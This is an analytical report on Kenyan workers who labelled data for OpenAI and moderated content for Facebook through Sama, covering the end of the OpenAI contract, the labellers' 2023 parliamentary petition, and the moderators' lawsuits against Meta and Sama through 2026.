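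The four employees, however, said managers had told them that TIME's investigation of the Facebook work prompted the decision. On 17 February, three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues on Slack, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Other internal messages showed executives struggling with the bad publicity. One client, a Lufthansa subsidiary called zeroG, wanted Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from Sama's website, and later ended its business with the company.

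Gonzalez's message fits both explanations. The image pilot began the same month, and the sentence Perrigo quoted gives no reason for the decision. Perrigo also gave no date for the East Africa team's complaint, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the article. Sama went on moderating for Facebook, the actual subject of the article, for another year, which counts against publicity as the whole explanation. But the Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, about 20 times as much as the OpenAI contracts, and would have been much harder to give up. Both things probably mattered, since a request for illegal images would alarm most companies and TIME had just called Sama a "sweatshop".

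Later statements did not settle why the contract ended. In July 2023 Sama told the Journal that it had cancelled the contract because of a dispute with OpenAI over a related project, which matches its earlier account of the images. OpenAI told TheWrap that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama then said it was leaving content moderation. Sama did not announce that exit until January 2023, so OpenAI may have been describing an exchange that took place after the cancellation.

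Sama's human resources staff gave the workers the news in late February 2022. One employee recalled being told that the company no longer wanted to expose people to such content. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," the employee told Perrigo. Sama moved most of them to lower-paid projects without the monthly $70 bonus, which had made up nearly 30% of an agent's salary and bonus combined. Others lost their jobs.

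### The petition to the National Assembly

On 11 July 2023 four former Sama workers, Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of their colleagues. Mulinya had also been a team leader, Okinyi had been a quality analyst, and Kairu had labelled violent passages. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) quoted from the petition at length but called it "court documents". It was a parliamentary petition, which asks the Assembly to inquire or legislate and cannot lead to an award of damages.

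The petitioners said that Sama hired them on temporary contracts that did not sufficiently describe the job. They alleged that they received no psychosocial support and developed illnesses including PTSD, depression, insomnia and sexual dysfunction. They said Sama sent them home, already ill, when the OpenAI contract ended abruptly. They also complained that Sama let them go without giving them everything it owed them, according to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*.

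They asked the Assembly to:

- investigate working conditions at Sama and at other companies in Kenya that do content moderation and AI work for firms such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young Kenyans in these jobs
- recommend withdrawing the licences of companies that contribute to exploitation
- pass a law on the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and extend the Employment Act's protection to outsourced workers
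- make exposure to harmful content an occupational hazard under health and safety law.

Mutemi was the petitioners' lawyer, and Foxglove backed them. Truthout's *Kenyan Workers Who Trained ChatGPT Demand Govt Investigate Work Conditions* quotes Twitter posts by a lawyer it calls Mercy Sumbi, who is apparently Mutemi. She wrote that "we have filed a petition" on behalf of young Kenyans whose lives the work had ruined. In a statement quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, Mutemi urged lawmakers to investigate "Kenya's content moderation offices" immediately.

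It is unclear whether the petition cites TIME. None of the passages that these outlets quoted mentions the magazine, its documents or the $12.50 rate, and the petitioners' complaint of poor pay appears in them without a figure. The journalists made the connection themselves. Musau mentioned the 2022 investigation as background, while Truthout and Condia presented the January 2023 findings alongside the petition. The petitioners knew firsthand what the job was like, but Perrigo's article had already made public what OpenAI paid Sama.

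The petition's main addition to the reporting was four people who gave their names. It is unclear whether they were the four employees who had spoken to Perrigo. Three of them also appeared on the Journal's podcast on the day of the filing, where Okinyi said that he had withdrawn from his wife and stepdaughter because of what he was reading, and that they had left him. The complaint about the contracts and the claim about unpaid dues were also new. Perrigo had reported what Sama paid the labellers but not what it told them before they started. The press reports give no amounts for the unpaid dues.

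Some of the petitioners' allegations go further than what they said in interviews. They told parliament that they had no psychosocial support "throughout the contract". But Okinyi described counselling sessions to the Journal, complaining that the counsellors asked basic questions such as how his day had been, and Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor was not qualified. A complaint that support was poor or hard to get would be consistent with what Perrigo's sources said. The petitioners also said that Sama sent the workers home, but Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya moved to other projects at the company and left at the end of 2022. The claim may be true of other labellers, since Perrigo reported that some lost their jobs.

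OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that the work was "challenging" and the workers' efforts "immensely valuable". It said that people should do such work "humanely and willingly", and that it shared its own ethical and wellness standards for data annotators. It did not respond to the specific allegations. Sama told the Journal that its leaders had been unaware of the project's psychological effects, that it supported its workers in every way possible, and that it no longer took on content moderation. In 2024 Sama told Wangari that it had never completed its "pilot project" with OpenAI. If Sama meant the text work, that phrase understated a project that involved three contracts and five months of labelling. OpenAI declined to answer Wangari's questions.

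### What parliament did

There is no public sign that the National Assembly acted on the petition. Wangari mentioned it in May 2024, ten months after the filing, without reporting any hearing or decision. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) gives the status, as of 20 August 2026, of 118 petitions going back to November 2022. The ChatGPT workers' petition is not among them. Its absence does not prove that the Assembly rejected it. The 2023 petitions on the list are numbered up to 82, but 29 numbers are missing, and the workers' petition may have received one of those without reaching the floor of the House.

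Other petitions about technology got further than the workers' petition. A petition to ban TikTok reached the House on 15 August 2023, five weeks after the workers filed theirs. A committee reported on it in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026. Motorcycle riders and couriers who asked for legal recognition of app-based work waited less than seven months, from September 2024 to April 2025.

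The law that the workers wanted does not appear to exist either, as the news agency AFP reports that Kenya has no law regulating data labelling. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* describes a later case in which 35 tech workers asked a court to stop the Assembly from considering a bill that they believe would make matters worse. They said that the president had announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

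None of the three cases that Nzili and Sumbi brought over Facebook's moderation names OpenAI. When the labellers petitioned parliament, Nairobi News reported that they had not yet sued Sama or OpenAI, and there is no report of a suit since. OpenAI has therefore answered their allegations only in statements to the press.

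## What happened when Sama dismissed its moderators, and what have the courts decided?

At a meeting in Nairobi on 10 January 2023, Sama's managers told the company's Facebook moderators that their department would close. The chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, was present. About 260 people would lose their jobs on 28 February, a date Sama later moved to 31 March. TIME published its ChatGPT investigation eight days after the meeting, so that article cannot have caused the closure.

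On 20 March Nzili and Sumbi Advocates filed a constitutional petition on behalf of the moderators against Sama, two Meta companies and Majorel, the contractor taking over the work. The moderators asked for reinstatement, a year's pay, lifelong treatment for any mental illness caused by the job, and fixed damages of up to 51 million shillings each. They also claimed back pay, arguing that they should have earned 400,000 shillings a month.

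Accounts differ on how many people sued, but the total was probably about 183. In the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a ruling of 20 April, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi wrote that 43 people had filed the petition and 183 others had joined them, which would make 226. But the ruling lists only 183 petitioners, one of them twice, so 183 was probably the total, with about 140 people joining the original 43. The Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) puts the number who joined at 133, but the judges' numbering of the parties implies 184 moderators in all. Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) also gives 184. The figure of 260 covers everyone Sama was dismissing, whether or not they sued.

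### Why Sama closed the department

The moderators called the redundancy a sham and said its only cause was Daniel Motaung's lawsuit of May 2022. (In Reuters' *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024), the reason they gave is that they had organised a union.) Sama called the closure a business decision. The evidence that the Employment and Labour Relations Court set out in its ruling of 2 June 2023 contains several versions of that decision:

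- Moderators said that managers at the meeting had blamed Meta for refusing to renew the contract.
- In the notice it emailed that day, Sama wrote that it had chosen to concentrate on labelling images for AI and would not renew the contract itself.
- In a letter to the Nairobi labour office, Sama wrote that it had lost its service contracts, according to Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a moderator who saw the letter only when Sama filed it in court.
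- Annpeace Alwala, the Sama vice-president who swore its main affidavit, denied that anyone had blamed Meta at the meeting. But Kiana Monique Arendse, the first petitioner, pointed to a paragraph in which Alwala herself referred to Meta ending the contract.

Sama also gave two reasons for moving the last working day to 31 March. It told the moderators that the extension would give them more time to prepare. Alwala said under oath that Meta had asked for it so that Meta's new contractor could finish setting up.

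Who ended the contract matters because redundancy in Kenyan law means that an employee's work is no longer needed. If Sama had left the business, it no longer needed moderators, but Meta still did. If Meta was their employer, as the moderators claimed, their jobs had moved to Majorel.

The changing explanations make Sama's account less credible but do not establish retaliation. A company might well drop a line of work that had brought it a lawsuit and a year of bad publicity without wanting to punish the staff. Arendse swore that Sama had stopped renewing some contracts after Motaung sued, and had moved people whose contracts ran out after September 2022 onto monthly ones. That suggests Sama was planning the closure well before January, but it is consistent with either retaliation or a wish to leave a troublesome business. The moderators also suspected that Meta was cutting ties with Sama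 because of the suit. Alwala's evidence that Sama had a separate data labelling contract with Meta makes a complete break somewhat less likely.

The moderators also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Some said Majorel had given their time at Sama as the reason for rejecting them. Majorel denied discriminating and said the email one applicant had produced only acknowledged her application.

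Sama claimed to have consulted its staff, and Alwala listed four meetings, on 18 January and 2, 21 and 28 February. But Sama issued the termination notices on 8 February, so the last two meetings could hardly have influenced the decision.

### The sworn evidence and TIME's report

Three moderators swore affidavits in support of the request for interim orders, which apply until a court decides the case and do not settle who is right. Two of them, Gebrekidan (hired in 2021) and Mahlet Yilma Lemma (an Ethiopian hired in 2019), described the job in detail. Nobody had cross-examined them or Alwala. Most of Perrigo's sources were anonymous and may have included the same people, so where the affidavits agree with his article, they do not necessarily confirm it independently.

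| | TIME in 2022 | Moderators' affidavits | Sama's affidavit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertised | "Call center agents" | Amharic-speaking call centre agents | The offer letter said "Content Moderator" |
| Time per item | 50 seconds, varying from 36 to 70 | 60 seconds or less | No pressure to finish within 60 seconds |
| Videos | Watch the first 15 seconds | Watch the first and last 15 seconds | No reply on this point in the ruling |
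| Daily breaks | One hour | One hour, including tea | An hour for lunch and two 15-minute tea breaks |

The court documents support TIME most firmly on pay. Gebrekidan's offer, which the judge examined, gave her a basic salary of 40,000 shillings a month and an allowance of 20,000 for working abroad. The total matches the 60,000 shillings before tax that Perrigo had seen on foreign moderators' payslips. A Kenyan on the same basic salary without the allowance would have earned a third less, close to the 30% gap that Kenyan members of the Alliance had complained about.

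The accounts of recruitment are also similar. Lemma said her interviewers asked what she found offensive on social media, which puzzled her because she had applied to a call centre. Her offer letter of 23 April 2019 named the job as content moderation, but she did not know what that was. She flew to Nairobi four days later and found out during training. Alwala replied that trainers showed recruits sample content, that wellness staff tested their resilience, and that anyone could turn the job down. Lemma had already moved countries by that stage. Sama had said in its 2022 blog post that candidates saw samples from the first interview. The judge's summary of Alwala's evidence mentions samples only at the training stage, which is closer to the moderators' accounts.

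Lemma said she had to handle between 500 and 1,000 items a day. Alwala called this impossible, since 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would take more than 16 hours. The arithmetic is right, but Lemma had described 60 seconds as a maximum. In an eight-hour day, she would have about 58 seconds for each of 500 items, which is in line with TIME's figures. With 1,000 items she would have about 29 seconds each, less than the lowest target anyone gave Perrigo, so Lemma may have exaggerated the top of her range or been describing unusually busy days.

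Alwala also swore that Sama did not put moderators on improvement plans or dismiss them for being slow. Perrigo's sources had described penalties for slowness. The performance reviews Perrigo saw don't show which account is right, since Sama could have scored speed without dismissing anyone for it. Gebrekidan said speed affected moderators' pay instead, through performance bonuses.

The difference over videos is harder to explain. Perrigo saw the written guidelines, so his account is better evidence of what they contained, though Facebook may have changed them at some point. Lemma was recalling training she had received four years earlier.

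Alwala said that moderators' mental health support included accredited counsellors available at any hour, a scheduled session every two weeks, and insurance that covered a million shillings of hospital treatment and 50,000 of outpatient care. If it worked as she described, this was an improvement on 2019, when Kenyan members of the Alliance were still waiting for promised medical cover. Gebrekidan replied that the counsellors were not psychologists, that sessions took place in groups, and that 50,000 shillings paid for little psychiatric care. Like one of Perrigo's sources, she said that using the blurring tools could lower a moderator's marks.

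The moderators' medical evidence was limited. Sama's lawyer later said they had produced a single report, about insomnia. In October 2021 a psychiatrist had linked Lemma's sleeplessness to her changing shifts and recommended day work. This supports the Alliance's earlier complaint about night shifts more than it supports the claim that violent content had made her ill.

Majorel's director, Sven De Cauter, swore that the moderators were "prosecuting their case in the media". He said the company had received the petition from a journalist before being served with it, and that negative news about Majorel followed. Arendse answered that the moderators did not control what the press wrote. The judge never ruled on the complaint, and he struck out De Cauter's affidavits because the lawyer who witnessed them had no practising certificate that year.

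### Could Meta be sued in Kenya?

Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no power over two companies registered in the United States and Ireland. Justice Jacob Gakeri of the Employment and Labour Relations Court ruled on this first, on 6 February 2023, in *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023). He refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case because its relationship with Sama was a matter for evidence at trial. But he found that Motaung had not proved that Meta did business in Kenya and had not obtained permission to serve court papers abroad. The court had therefore not yet assumed jurisdiction over Meta, and Gakeri gave Motaung a chance to correct this.

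The judge, Gakeri, wrote that Motaung appeared to have been employed by Sama, and left open whether Meta was his employer too. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, a 2026 overview of the litigation, Nothias writes that Motaung successfully argued that Meta was a party to his employment contract, and that evidence of Meta's extensive operations in Kenya helped to convince the judge. But the words Nothias quotes about those operations come from Gakeri's summary of Motaung's argument, which Gakeri did not accept.

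Gakeri complained that most of the documents attached to the petition were internet printouts without proper authentication, and that they did not show Meta's legal status in Kenya. He did not list the documents, so it is unclear whether they included press articles. Neither he nor the judges who ruled in April 2023, June 2023 and September 2024 relied on TIME or any other news report.

In July 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to halt Motaung's case while Meta appealed. In January 2024, according to Nothias, Gakeri gave Motaung permission to serve Meta abroad.

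The dismissed moderators had asked for that permission when they filed, and Nderi granted it the same day, which made their case simpler. On 20 April 2023, he held that the court had jurisdiction over Meta. He reasoned that the alleged violations had taken place in Kenya and that a company that controlled people's work could violate their rights without having a contract with them. He did not decide whether Meta had violated the moderators' rights or whether it employed them.

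### The June 2023 orders

Nderi had also temporarily blocked the dismissals. On 2 June Justice Byram Ongaya, who was handling the case while Nderi was on leave, replaced those orders with broader ones meant to last until the case ended. He barred Meta and Sama from carrying out the redundancy and extended any contracts that were about to expire. Meta could use Majorel only if Sama's moderators kept their jobs on the same terms or better. The companies also had to provide proper psychiatric care and sort out foreign moderators' immigration papers, and Majorel could not reject applicants for having worked at Sama.

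Ongaya also found that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer and Sama merely its agent, because Meta owned the work, supplied the software, set the standards and provided the money for wages. He found that the job was inherently hazardous and that, on the face of it, Sama had no valid reason for the redundancy.

These findings rested on incomplete evidence. Neither Meta nor Sama had produced their outsourcing contract, and Ongaya held this against them. He had also rejected Meta's only affidavit, which its lawyers filed on 9 May but which had a signing date of 8 June.

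In August the parties began mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, with 21 days to settle. The talks failed in October. The broadcaster DW reported in *Kenya* (2023) that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time" and of consistently refusing to accept responsibility.

The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for not paying their wages as ordered. On 7 December 2023 Nderi refused, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the order and that the companies had done what they thought was lawful. The ruling decided only the question of contempt, not whether Meta owed the moderators money. Sama welcomed the decision and said it was still "open and eager" to reach a settlement, according to TimesLIVE's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

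The deadlock also hurt Majorel's new recruits. Business Daily's *Court dismisses contempt charges against Facebook owner Mark Zuckerberg* reports that the company had 230 people waiting to start work on the project, most of them foreigners. Majorel's lawyer later said that the company had dismissed more than 200 staff that December because the orders prevented it from moderating.

### Two appeal judgments on one day

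On 20 September 2024 the same three Court of Appeal judges gave two judgments, one against Meta and one in its favour. In the first, they rejected Meta's attempts to be removed from both cases. They held that whether Meta operated in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators were disputed facts that needed a full hearing. They also upheld Nderi's decision to extend his temporary orders until his court could hear the application for longer-lasting ones.

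The second judgment, the Court of Appeal's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety". The judges said he had effectively written a final judgment before anyone had tested the evidence. They found the same fault in his orders because extending every contract, for example, assumed an answer to who employed whom. Mutemi argued that the companies could not appeal against the finding that Meta was the principal employer, since it was not among the orders. The judges replied that the finding could still prejudice a fair trial.

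Press coverage focused on the first judgment. Nothias calls the day's outcome a "significant blow" to Meta and describes the June 2023 orders without mentioning that the appeal judges had cancelled them. Because of that cancellation, Ongaya's finding about Meta no longer stands, although people still cite it. The appeal judges did not make the opposite finding about Meta, and they expressly left the trial court to decide whether the redundancy was lawful. The moderators can still win on both points, but they lost the orders protecting their jobs in the meantime.

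### The cases in 2026

Both cases were still open in March 2026, according to Nothias, and there is no sign of a trial judgment in either by December. In August, 30 former moderators were reportedly suing for 3.6 billion shillings. It is unclear who represents them or whether this is a new case. The claim comes to 120 million shillings each, more than double the fixed damages in the 2023 petition, so it is probably not just the total that 30 of those petitioners had already asked for.

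A proposed law would shield companies that outsource work to Kenya from claims by their contractors' staff. Its final wording would determine whether it could affect cases already in court.

Sama laid off more staff in 2026 after losing other work for Meta, and by November it was selling its assets. If little money is left after Sama pays its other creditors, the moderators may get substantial compensation only if they prove that Meta is liable too.
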